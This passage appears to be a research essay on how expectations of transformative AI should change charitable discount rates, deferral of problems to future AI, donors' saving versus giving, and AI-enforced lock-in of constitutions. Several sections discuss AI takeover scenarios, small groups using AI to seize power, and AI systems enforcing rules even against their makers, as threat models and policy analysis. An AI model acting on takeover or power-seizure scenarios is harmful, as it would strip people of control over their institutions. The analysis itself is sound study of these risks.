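For a benefit that starts immediately and would otherwise last forever, the rule counts ten years' worth, close to the nine counted at a 10% obsolescence rate. The two methods differ much more for projects that start late. Programme B keeps 9% of its value at the 10% rate but only 2.5% under the rule, because just one of its forty years falls within the limit. A hard limit also makes a project that finishes in year eleven look worthless compared with one that finishes in year ten, although nobody can date the transition that precisely.

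Grilo accepted the advice for anyone who shared the reviewers' expectations about AI, but did not hold those expectations. Grilo preferred researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate of twenty years until AI can do all remote work, and considered an ordinary 3% discount rate adequate. The two figures are roughly consistent, since a constant 3.4% chance each year gives a median of about twenty years.

Grilo then found that only one of the invertebrate charities he recommended would survive a strict limit. This was the Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies producers with machines that stun shrimp before slaughter. It takes about a year for a donation to lead to an agreement with a producer, and another seven months to get the machine running. That leaves 3.42 years of benefit within a five-year limit and 8.42 years within a ten-year one. Grilo's original estimate assumed ten years of benefit, so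 the charity would keep 34% or 84% of its value. The other charities he recommended all involved research, which takes longer to help any animal.

The ten-year figure makes the charity look somewhat better than it is. A stunner can start work quickly and still deliver most of its benefit years later. At a 10% obsolescence rate, ten years of benefit that begin 1.58 years after the donation keep about 52% of their value, well below 84%. At 25%, they keep about 21%. Projects that people call fast often start quickly but deliver their benefits over many years, and the discount applies to each of those years.

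### GiveWell's four per cent

Global health evaluators discounted for upheaval long before the current argument about AI. In a memo, GiveWell (2020) recommends a discount rate of 4% a year for gains in income and spending. Of this, 1.7 percentage points reflect the expectation that people will grow richer, so extra money will matter less to them. Another 0.9 points account for benefits that the estimates leave out, such as better nutrition and lower stress, which build on one another over time. The remaining 1.4 points cover "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that a major economic change, a catastrophe or political instability prevents the expected benefits.

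Those 1.4 points amount to a low obsolescence rate. On its own, it implies a 50% chance that the world will stay suitable for about fifty years. GiveWell separately accounts for the ordinary risk that a beneficiary dies, and it does not discount the value of preventing deaths. The memo presents the rate as a matter of judgement, and one of the two researchers who considered it would have preferred 6%.

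In 2022 a critic argued that 1.4% was too low for anyone who took AI forecasts seriously. At the time, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave even odds of transformative AI by 2040, equivalent to 3.8% a year. The median forecast in a survey of 738 experts was 2059, equivalent to 1.9% a year. The critic took Cotra's figure, added a little for wars, pandemics and other upheavals, and arrived at a total discount rate of 7% instead of 4%. That would reduce GiveWell's estimates for deworming charities by about 45%, while a total rate of 5% would reduce them by 19%.

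Deworming is so sensitive to the discount rate because its main benefit comes late. Charities give children pills against parasitic worms, hoping the children will earn more as adults. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* explains that the estimates rely on several decades of higher earnings, whereas charities that prevent deaths get much of their value from a benefit GiveWell does not discount. The reported cuts are about what you would expect if the typical dollar of extra earnings arrived 21 or 22 years after treatment. Sanjay Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, recommended a discount rate of 4.8% for other reasons and found a drop of about 15%, which fits the same pattern.

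One reader replied to the critic that transformative AI might not affect the poorest countries until years after it arrived. The critic agreed that a slower transition would lengthen the delay and that this weakened the conclusion, which had tacitly assumed a quick move to collapse or to economic growth of at least 20% a year. The reader's point has some force for deworming in particular, because the relevant date is when wages in rural Kenya or India stop depending on workers' health, which may be some time after a laboratory first builds a system that could replace those workers.

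In reply to a reader's question, GiveWell wrote that raising its discount rate from 4% to 10% would lower its estimate of future earnings for all its top charities and make deworming look less cost-effective, but that it did not expect to change its list of top charities. That answer is plausible for organisations that prevent deaths from malaria within a year or two, though it leaves open whether the deaths themselves should be discounted. Joshi complains that GiveWell applies the risk of catastrophe to some outcomes and not to others. The complaint is fair for a catastrophe that would kill the people the charity had saved, but not for a change that only made mosquito nets obsolete, because those people would lose nothing.

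The 4% rate was still under debate in January 2026. GiveWell had commissioned a review of it from Rethink Priorities, whose own prioritisation model now includes an AI discount. That review, *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, tentatively recommended keeping the 1.4 points for temporal uncertainty unchanged. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that three evaluators broadly approved of the review's coverage but disagreed about how to discount health benefits. One of the three, in *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), found constant rates of 4.0% or 4.3% reasonable for money and saw no point in worrying about the difference, since the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least as much. An allowance for AI, by contrast, could add several percentage points.

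GiveWell's recent publications do not make clear how much of its discount rate, if any, is for AI. *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) mentions a discount for "possible fundamental changes that would render the program ineffective" but gives no figure and does not mention AI. In *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, staff answered questions about an uncertain future by discussing cuts in government aid. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) is about using AI to critique GiveWell's own work. This is typical of the field, according to Deena Mousa, a programme officer in global health, who writes that global health philanthropy "has historically assumed relative continuity with the past".

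Using any single rate also has a mathematical problem, and the 2022 critic raised a version of this objection by arguing for a probability distribution over rates. Suppose a donor thinks h is equally likely to be 3% or 25%. At the average rate of 14%, programme B keeps about 4% of its value. But B keeps 43% of its value if the rate is 3% and 0.6% if it is 25%, which averages to 22%. Discounting at the average rate therefore undervalues B more than fivefold, because long-term projects get nearly all their value from the possibility that upheaval is a long way off, and a single middling rate gives that possibility too little weight.

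### Spending on fast and slow projects together

Nobody with a large budget has to choose one kind of project. A simple model from 2022 therefore asks how a funder should divide its spending over time. Fast projects, such as supplying pain relief, help only in the year the money goes out. Slow ones, such as better schooling or animal welfare laws, add to a stock of continuing benefits, B, which changes according to

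dB/dt = c·xᵅ − λB

Here x is the yearly spending on slow projects, c is how effective they are, α stands for diminishing returns and λ is the rate at which old benefits fade. The model multiplies each year's benefits from fast and slow projects by the probability that AGI has not yet arrived and by an ordinary discount for other risks. Unspent money earns interest. If the funder gets a year's warning of AGI, it spends all its remaining money on fast projects.

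In the main example, the best fast projects do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. The funder's capital grows by 5% a year, the discount for other risks is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. If there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, the funder should support both kinds of project. If that chance is reached by 2030 instead, the funder should shift spending towards the fast ones.

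The size of that shift depends heavily on the assumptions. In this example, a slow project eventually does twenty times as much good as it does in its first year, which is equivalent to its benefits fading by 5% a year. Leaving diminishing returns aside, the fast project wins only if the combined yearly risk from AI and everything else exceeds about 16%. Other risks account for 3%, so AI has to contribute about 13%. A 50% chance by 2030, counted from 2022, is only about 8% a year. Even the shorter forecast would therefore not justify abandoning slow work, and much of the fast spending in the example happens because the best slow projects run out. The model's creator warned that it was sensitive to its inputs and meant as an illustration.

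One commenter found the idea close to parody, arguing that a funder who really believed AGI was about to transform the world would surely try to influence the transformation rather than rush to provide pain relief before it began. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, the same commenter later conceded that this had suggested too stark a choice between proven health charities and speculative work on AI safety. Still, the model compares two ways of helping before the deadline and makes an important omission by giving no value to anything that changes what happens afterwards.

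A podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to transformative AI, goes further and rejects the deadline. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that investments could grow ten- to a hundredfold, and that donors should spend most of their money during the period of very rapid AI progress, not before it. If they are right, a dollar spent on a fast project today has a much higher opportunity cost than the model's 5% return implies.

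### Does a short horizon always favour near-term work?

*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* argues for preferring immediate results to those five or more years away. A 2026 reply argues that transformative AI does not settle the choice, because few people think there is less than a 10% chance that the world avoids very significant change over the next ten years. As long as that chance remains, the reply argues, a long-term project is still the better choice if it would be worth five times as much as the short-term alternative.

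The principle is sound, but requiring the long-term project to be five times as valuable is too lenient. If it succeeds only in the 10% of cases where the world stays familiar, and the short-term project always succeeds, the long-term project must be more than ten times as valuable when it succeeds. Five times the value would match the short-term project only if the chance of continuity were 20%, or if upheaval also halved the short-term project's value.

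The comparison then depends on what happens after year ten. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance of reaching year ten implies a risk of about 21% a year. At that rate programme A keeps 64% of its value and programme B barely 1%, because the risk continues throughout B's forty years. B's payoff would have to be about 53 times as large as A's. But the 10% may instead represent a world in which AI progress has stalled and nothing dramatic happens for decades. In that case B keeps the full 10%, and its payoff need only be six to ten times as large as A's. A donor who relies on the reply should therefore have a view about why the world would still be familiar in 2036. A stall caused by a ban or a technical limit could last. If the world is familiar only because AI is a little late, the project will probably fail a few years later.

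Slow projects were already fragile without AI, as the reply also points out. Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on the welfare of wild animals, needs five conditions to hold for fifteen years or more: funding continues, politics stay stable, democratic institutions survive, people still influence natural environments, and people make policy with those environments in mind. If each condition had an independent 97% chance of lasting through any given year, the chance of all five lasting fifteen years would be only about 10%. AI therefore raises a discount that should already have been steep. The reply's guess is that AI makes short-term projects look better by a factor of perhaps three or four. For benefits that arrive in year fifteen instead of year two, that corresponds to an extra risk of 8% to 10% a year, close to the rate the reviewers suggested for egg promises.

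A factor of that size often doesn't change which of two projects looks better, because it matters only when they were close to begin with. On Šimčikas's own weighting of different kinds of pain, stunning shrimp was already about fifty times as cost-effective as the average future work of Anima International in Poland, so someone who accepts those weights would prefer the shrimp work without any discount for AI. Even when the factor does change the ranking, a large funder might keep funding a small field in case the world doesn't change much, since rebuilding the field later would be slow. But a careful estimate of the field's long-term value would already include much of that benefit.

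According to the reply, some donors probably prefer quick results for another reason, which philosophers call difference-making risk aversion. These donors are reluctant to support something that will probably achieve nothing, even when its average result is better. Suppose one project is certain to free 100 hens from cages and another has a 10% chance of freeing 2,000. The second frees 200 on average. A donor who values their own contribution by the square root of the number of hens would score the first project 10 and the second about 4.5. The second would need a 10% chance of freeing 10,000 hens to match the first, whereas 1,000 would be enough for a donor who cared only about the average.

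This attitude is hard to justify from the hens' point of view, since they gain the same whoever frees them. Donors who are cautious about how animals fare overall, rather than about their own contribution, could even reach the opposite conclusion, because a cage-free promise keeps helping hens if farms survive the upheaval. If the upheaval ends animal farming, the promise achieves nothing further, but no hens need it.

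## Leaving problems to later AI, or waiting to see

A discount for upheaval assumes that AI will cut a project's benefits short. Many people who expect superintelligence go further and conclude that most problems need no early work, because AI will soon deal with them better than people can. This is a form of deferral, which means leaving a problem for more capable AI, or for better-informed people, to handle later.

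The usual argument for deferral depends on alignment. AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims of the people who build or direct it. The argument runs:

1. If superintelligence is aligned, people will use it to solve the problem.
2. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the problem will no longer matter.
3. Superintelligence will be either aligned or misaligned.
4. Therefore only alignment needs early work.

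The premises cover only what happens after superintelligence arrives, so the conclusion goes too far even if they are true. A child who would die of malaria next year gains nothing from a cure in 2035. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a biologist starts from nearly the same two outcomes and decides to give generously to global health now. If superintelligence goes badly, the biologist will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need much help.

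Those who would leave other problems to later AI but work on alignment now also need to explain why alignment is different. Researchers at Rethink Priorities point out that if later AI will do everything better, it might do alignment research better too. The obvious reason to treat alignment differently is that people have to finish alignment work before they can trust the AI that would take it over. If so, alignment cannot wait for the AI that would solve it, and other problems may not be able to wait either.

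Someone could reject deferral and still spend everything on AI because they think work on AI does the most good, even if they believe other projects would also do some good.

### Aligned with whom?

Anyone who expects aligned AI to solve a problem is assuming that humans will keep control and that those in control will want the problem solved. Alignment guarantees only that the AI does what those people intend. If a small group with no interest in malaria directs the AI, malaria could persist even though the AI is perfectly aligned. Under broader control, the AI would follow the majority's priorities and might make factory farming cheaper instead of ending it. An AI that obeys the law would also be constrained by the laws that block solutions now, so people would still have to campaign to change them.

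Suppose there is an 80% chance that humans keep control, a 60% chance that those in charge then want a given problem solved, and a 75% chance that they then use AI to solve it before the damage is permanent. The chance that AI solves the problem is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 36%. In another 44% of cases, humans keep control but the problem is not solved in time. The deferral argument leaves out those cases by treating the last two probabilities as 100%.

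### Work that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) answer the argument at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, so much that decades of progress happen in years or months. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, scientists who search for drugs by hand will find them only a little sooner than AI would.

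Other problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. AI may be able to disrupt public debate before it can help anyone govern that disruption. A few people might use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. Superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power, because those people would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, since AI systems could seize power more easily alongside willing humans who already had some. The argument for leaving problems to later AI does not cover this outcome, in which AI does what its owners want at everyone else's expense.

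Sometimes people have to act early to leave a decision for later. For example, an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now would give society time to consult superintelligence about who should own the stars. Without an agreement, the first country able to launch probes might decide this on its own.

Opportunities to influence a problem can also disappear long before the problem becomes urgent. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. This gives some reason to hope that new precedents would last too, although for most of that time nobody could make much money by breaking the agreement.

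Time lags give a firmer reason to start early, because some are fixed by law or by how fast people learn. AI might draft a treaty in an afternoon, but an American president elected in 2028 would normally hold office until January 2033. Anyone who wants a careful president during an intelligence explosion in 2031 therefore has to help elect one in 2028. Officials also need time to learn enough to judge the advice AI gives them, and they may not manage it once events speed up.

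### A bargain that depends on ignorance

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Both options give the same share on average, but going from nothing to a fifth of the world's resources probably matters far more to a country than going from four fifths to all of them.

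One way to represent this is to score each outcome by the square root of the share. A guaranteed 20% scores about 0.45, while a 20% chance of getting everything scores 0.2. A rival with the other 80% chance of winning also gains from a deal, because a guaranteed 80% scores about 0.89 and its gamble only 0.8. Both countries should therefore sign before the race ends, because afterwards the winner already has everything and sharing would only lower its score.

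The result holds only if each extra slice matters less than the one before. A government that valued every slice equally would be indifferent between the deal and the gamble, and one that could not tolerate any rival would gamble.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China have even odds of winning. Each country has 10 units of resources now and would end up with 10,000 if it won or 1 if it lost. Each values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give it 5,000. A country would prefer the gamble to an even split only if its chance of winning were above about 92%.

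Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more, normally favours waiting. Here it can favour acting early, because waiting can eliminate the choice.

Such a deal is hard to enforce once the winner is strong enough to ignore everyone else. The two countries could agree to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, or build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers. Nobody has tried either on this scale. Early deals also bind people before they have thought carefully about what they want, so Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends limiting how much of the future anyone can stake and providing ways to cancel clearly misconceived deals.

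### Changing the help itself

Early work on a problem, such as collecting good data or breaking the problem into well-defined questions, may let AI start on it several months sooner. In an intelligence explosion, AI could do an enormous amount of useful work in those months, perhaps before the problem becomes urgent.

The technology helps only if the people making decisions can use it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff in advance. Public access matters too, because if only the heads of a few AI companies had superintelligent advice, they would be hard to hold to account.

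Developers also decide whether an AI adviser would flatter a politician and help them seize power, or refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI that is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and then receives a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses, and leaving that decision to the AI would already assume an answer.

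Early human research may help too, even if AI later does far more of it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two simple models. If human and AI research add together, 10 units of human work add only 1% to 1,000 units of AI work. If human understanding multiplies what AI achieves, increasing it from 10 units to 11 raises the total by 10%. The multiplicative model is more plausible where the bottleneck is judging the AI's results, because a person who has worked on a problem can supervise an AI as a professor supervises a student. The additive model seems more accurate for drug candidates that a laboratory can simply test.

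### What can wait, and how sure anyone can be

MacAskill and Moorhouse would put off most preparation for nanotechnology and for technologies that reshape human preferences, because both will probably come late in the explosion. They would still have a few people develop expertise, in case those technologies affect more urgent problems.

*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on research into AI strategy, goes considerably further and recommends assuming that questions about the later stages can wait unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise. That would postpone most work on dividing up galaxies, designing laws for superintelligent agents and deciding exactly how companies should respond when an AI reports on its own welfare. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, single out space governance and digital minds for early attention. The two views still overlap, because the essay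 makes exceptions for precedents, coalitions and hard-to-reverse decisions.

The essay argues that there are too few researchers for all the open questions, and that AI will soon add vast research capacity. It treats the early period as ending a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches a hundred times today's level. Its rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range of one and a half to fifteen.

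The philosopher Toby Ord objected in a comment on *Which questions can't we punt?* that nobody can be sure the extra research from AI will arrive in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI increases the work done on a question more than a hundredfold before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it adds almost nothing. Working on the question now is worth about half as much as it would be without AI. If the chance of AI help is 90%, it is worth about a tenth as much. A researcher's best project in one area is often more than twice as good as their best in another, so halving the value of one will often not change which project is best.

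Ord also calculated how a whole field should divide its effort. If each doubling of effort on a question adds the same value, effort should be proportional to the chance that early work will matter. If two questions are equally important, but one is urgent and AI has a 50% chance of dealing with the other, the field should put twice as much effort into the urgent one. If the chance is 90%, it should put in ten times as much, which still leaves the other question more than a token effort.

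Owen Cotton-Barratt, defending the essay, accepted the arithmetic but thought confidence above 90% was often reasonable. People before the industrial revolution could safely have predicted that humanity would get much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. Cotton-Barratt expects that people will want AI tools for strategy and will probably have started building them before AI has its most radical effects.

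Ord still thought that few questions deserved such confidence. Outsiders may not have access to the best AI. People may need the analysis earlier than expected, because persuading others takes time. AI may also become brilliant at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists the assumption that capabilities arrive together as a common mistake. AI does worse on open-ended research than on problems with checkable answers, which gives some support to the worry that philosophy will lag behind.

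The seemingly small remaining disagreement has a large effect on the value of early work. If a hundredfold increase in research leaves early work with 1% of its value, moving from 50% to 90% confidence in that increase cuts the expected value of early work roughly fivefold, as does moving from 90% to 99%. Ord's reasons for doubt can therefore matter even if they are unlikely to hold. Even a 5% chance that the people who need the analysis cannot get it would rule out 99% confidence.

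Cotton-Barratt complicated both positions by arguing that anyone working on a deferrable question should picture the world in which AI help doesn't come, because that is where the work matters. That world is probably in worse shape, and Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether people today have more or less influence over it. If early work achieved three times as much there, a 90% chance of AI help would reduce its value to about a third instead of a tenth. Making sure the help arrives may be better still, and Ord agreed that this could be important.

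### When good research is not enough

Ord and Cotton-Barratt were discussing questions that people can answer mainly by thinking, but most charitable projects also need money, permission and public support. Researchers at Rethink Priorities therefore suggest a test of whether AI is likely to solve a problem. The first step is to count how many of these the solution needs: a new invention, an affordable price, political or legal change, and cultural change. The second is to consider how much AI helps with each, and whether it also helps opponents.

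The more requirements a problem has, the less likely AI is to solve it completely. If a problem needs all four and AI has an independent 80% chance of delivering each, the chance of complete success is only 41%. The real chance will often be higher because the requirements are often linked. For example, both voters and legislators may come to support a change once a cheap new product is available.

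Malaria drugs do well on the test, because AI is already useful for drug discovery and no industry will use it to resist efforts against malaria. Getting drugs to patients is harder. The researchers point to HIV, for which excellent treatments exist but political changes in the United States have removed much of the support for delivering them. They cite an estimate that this kind of political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Preventing dictatorship does even worse on the test, because AI can help a ruler watch citizens as well as help citizens deliberate.

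The test is more useful for showing that deferral is risky than for estimating how large the risk is. If both sides of a political fight get the same AI, the richer side may gain more from it, or the side with the better case may finally be heard. A superintelligence might also be persuasive enough to overcome cultural resistance that human campaigners have failed to shift for decades, but whether it did so would depend on what its controllers wanted it to promote.

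One reader proposed a milder rule, under which AI reduces the value of other causes by 50% to 90% without making them worthless. The researchers agreed that AI can greatly reduce a project's value but rejected any general figure, because AI makes some work more valuable. For example, restricting the ingredients for biological weapons is only moderately useful while few people know how to make such weapons. If AI spreads that knowledge, getting the ingredients may become the main remaining obstacle.

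### Saving until the dust settles

A donor who doubts that AI will solve a problem may still want to wait. If nobody knows which methods will work after the transition, it seems sensible to save the money and choose once the dust has settled. Waiting does more good than spending now if

g × s × r > 1

where g is how many times over the money grows, s is the chance that the donor can still direct it, and r is how much good a dollar then does compared with a dollar today.

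Better information raises r. Suppose two methods each have a 50% chance of being the one that works after the transition, and the donor can fund only one. Choosing now wastes the money half the time, while a donor who waits can choose correctly every time, so the information alone doubles r. A donor who waits can also drop a plan if AI turns out to hinder it. The Rethink Priorities researchers reply that if AI is as likely to help a plan as to hinder it, the possibilities cancel out and the plan remains the best bet. That is right when comparing plans to carry out today, but it doesn't account for the option to wait.

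MacAskill and Davidson argue for saving because they expect a high g, with ten- to hundredfold returns, but they also expect r to rise. In their conversation for Forethought, they suggest that AI workers would remove the hiring problems that stop charities from growing quickly. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find exceptionally cost-effective opportunities for a while. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss paying AI researchers to work on neglected subjects, such as defences against engineered diseases and the ethics of population size.

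Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. Because it distributes money for donors, Manifund has an interest in earlier giving, and it suggests its own grant programme as a place to put $100 million, but its main argument still deserves a response.

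The argument is that other people's money will grow too. In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. If the donor waits for a tenfold return, people who hold AI shares today will have become donors giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. If impact is proportional to share of funding, waiting makes the donor's impact fifty times smaller.

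A lot of new charitable money seems to be coming. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) puts the company's pledge at about $100 billion if Anthropic is valued at $2 trillion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

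But the $100 billion is the value of the new fund's shares, not its annual spending. If the fund paid out 5% a year, it would add $5 billion annually at that valuation. If the example used that figure and everyone's money grew tenfold, the donor's share would fall from a half to about a seventh. Waiting would then break even if AI workers made each dollar achieve only three or four times as much. The co-founders' gifts would raise that threshold. A donor with unusual interests has less reason to worry about losing share, since the new money may never reach the causes they care about.

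The chance of losing influence affects s, because saved money is useless to a donor who is dead or whose property a new ruler refuses to recognise. By itself, a 50% chance of that only halves the value of waiting, which a tenfold return would easily outweigh. More importantly, the formula ignores how early spending can change the odds. Manifund argues that donors should act while humans still have power, and that saving hundreds of billions for AI to spend on solving alignment looks much like letting AI take over. Its most concrete suggestion is American elections, because they decide who will be in office during an intelligence explosion.

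The discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes a blunter version from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls saving "a really bad bet". Mowshowitz expects that by the time the money is available, humanity will either have lost or be winning, in which case it will have plenty of funding and its best opportunities will have passed. Carol N, who posted the reply, attributed the dispute to different views of what is at stake. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so donors could still influence a great deal after the danger of extinction had passed. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction has much less reason to save.

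Donors who wait may also lose the ability to spend well, because experienced people leave a field that stops hiring. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new researchers need time to find their bearings and new organisations need years to earn policymakers' trust, so giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. According to Forethought, MacAskill similarly worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from one real project after another, which no amount of AI thinking could speed up.

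MacAskill still supports some giving in the meantime. Manifund quotes him as saying that the best current spending is often whatever lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Jeff Kaufman similarly argues, in an essay read on the *EA Forum Podcast* (2026), that donations made now can build organisations that will be ready for the coming increase in donations. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do this, because they let charities grow and show donors which projects fail. Some practical work also has to be done well before a disaster to be useful in it. One commenter's examples were growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

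Donors who save also run the risk, which Forethought discusses, that their values will drift over a long wait. One remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a written constitution, which fixes the purpose but gives up some of the flexibility that made waiting attractive. MacAskill and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, who can usually put all their money into the best current opportunities without exhausting them.

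## Early action whose effects outlast the transition

A foundation's constitution can tie money to one purpose for as long as courts enforce it. Advanced AI might let people fix much larger things for much longer, such as a country's laws or the values of whoever runs it. Some work done now could then matter more because of AI, since whatever is in place when those arrangements harden may stay in place for a very long time. In the notation of the basic formula, this is the case for a large t, the benefit that arrives in the transformed era. One way to estimate it is to multiply three numbers:

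t = Δp × L × d

Δp is how much an act changes the probability of some lasting state. L is how many years that state lasts on average, and d is how much better each year is in that state than in the alternative.

Suppose a campaign has a 1 in 100,000 chance of adding a clause to a national charter that keeps a billion farm animals a year out of cages. If the charter lasts 10,000 years, the campaign provides an expected 100 million cage-free animal-years. McDonald's egg promise covers six million hens a year, so it provides about 60 million in its first decade. AI could increase L by making charters last longer, and d by making the affected population larger.

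L should include only the years in which the act still makes a difference, so it is easy to overstate. If another campaign would have won the same clause a century later, L is 100 and the value falls to one million animal-years. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, therefore requires of a lasting effect both that the new state persists and that the alternative state would have persisted without the act.

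Δp is easy to overstate too, because the effects of an early act have to survive the upheaval before anything can preserve them. If the campaign has a 1% chance of changing the law today, and today's law has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included in the charter, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000. Expecting AI to make institutions last is a reason to assume a large L, but we still need a reason to think that today's work will affect the institutions that last.

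### How AI could preserve a constitution

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, that becomes very hard to reverse. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it more exactly in *AGI and Lock-in*. They say a feature of society becomes locked in when there is real uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer likely outcomes afterwards. MacAskill discusses their paper at length in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

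Society can keep changing after such a moment. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but the long-run outcome could still depend on which country had won. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", partly because "lock-in" suggests that nobody is able to change course, whereas a ruler may be able to but never want to.

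In MacAskill's retelling, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a single dominant power that wants its constitution to last. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI the means to enforce it, for instance by building police and military robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.

The dominant power also needs to correct errors. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. If each of ten copies had an independent 1% chance of being lost in a year, and lost copies were replaced from the survivors annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 1 in 10²⁰. The AGIs doing the daily work may drift as they learn, so the dominant power periodically reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison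 and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court's interpretation.

The figure is this tiny only if the copies fail independently. Storing them apart protects against fires and bombs, but all ten would share any flaw in the original's training. In a paper for Forethought, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose putting an AI guardian on every probe that leaves the Solar System, and they name correlated failure among identical guardians as one of the main drawbacks.

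A country could lock in its own constitution without dominating the world, if it could hold on to its share of global power. Two countries could also build their military AI systems to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the other's systems would do. Verifying this would take a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has now.

### Which mechanisms need humans in charge?

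MacAskill lists several other developments that could make values or power last longer. Most would work just as well for AI systems that had taken over.

| Development | Why change would slow | Does it need human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution enforced by AI | The enforcer does not age or retire | Only if humans are to choose the text |
| Greatly extended human lives | Rulers stop dying and making way for others | Yes |
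| Minds that run on computers | A mind can last indefinitely and copy itself | No |
| Designed successors | Makers choose the next generation's preferences | No |
| Self-modification | People or digital minds make a belief permanent | No |
| Technological maturity | No new inventions upset the existing order | No |
| Concentrated power | No rival forces a change | No |
| Strong defence | Nobody can take anyone else's territory | No |

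Human control therefore affects what lasts more than whether anything lasts. A campaign to improve a constitution's wording relies on humans writing the constitution. If AI systems took over, the same technology would preserve their goals, and the campaign would have no lasting effect unless it had somehow influenced those goals.

Such influence is conceivable because choices about how today's AI systems behave may carry over to their successors. James Tillman's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, another paper from Forethought, identifies training data, company processes, user habits and public expectations as sources of this inertia. All four could weaken or disappear in a takeover. Tillman also sees the inertia mostly as a danger, since rules written for today's models might end up governing far more capable ones, and he recommends that companies make the rules easier to change.

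MacAskill argues that lasting control can begin with an imperfect mechanism. A government that can secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A government could last a very long time if each term in power led to a longer one, even if it risked losing power in every term. Suppose its first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the risk of losing power is 10% per term. Ten terms would cover about 10,000 years, and the government's chance of surviving them all would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the risk also halved with each term, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81%. But if the risk stayed at 1% a year, it would have almost no chance of lasting even a thousand years. The argument therefore depends on whether each period of security leads to a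 longer one, and no historical government has managed that for long.

### Would the future really settle down?

The usual objection to this is that an action's effects "wash out", or fade until they make no difference. Almost everything people did a few thousand years ago seems to have washed out, apart from helping humanity survive. MacAskill replies that past turbulence is weak evidence about a world where change has different causes. Change can be unpredictable for a while and then stop, as when a roulette ball settles in one slot.

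A commenter on MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, puts the argument more simply. Changes in technology, the economy and population drive much of the change in values and institutions. Once a burst of AI-driven growth and space settlement is over, those drivers will slow down, so values and institutions will change more slowly too. This makes it valuable to reach a good state before the slowdown. However, the argument makes the state of the world at the end of the burst important, and an act in 2026 comes at the beginning. Its effects would have to survive the most turbulent period in history, when earlier efforts are most likely to be undone.

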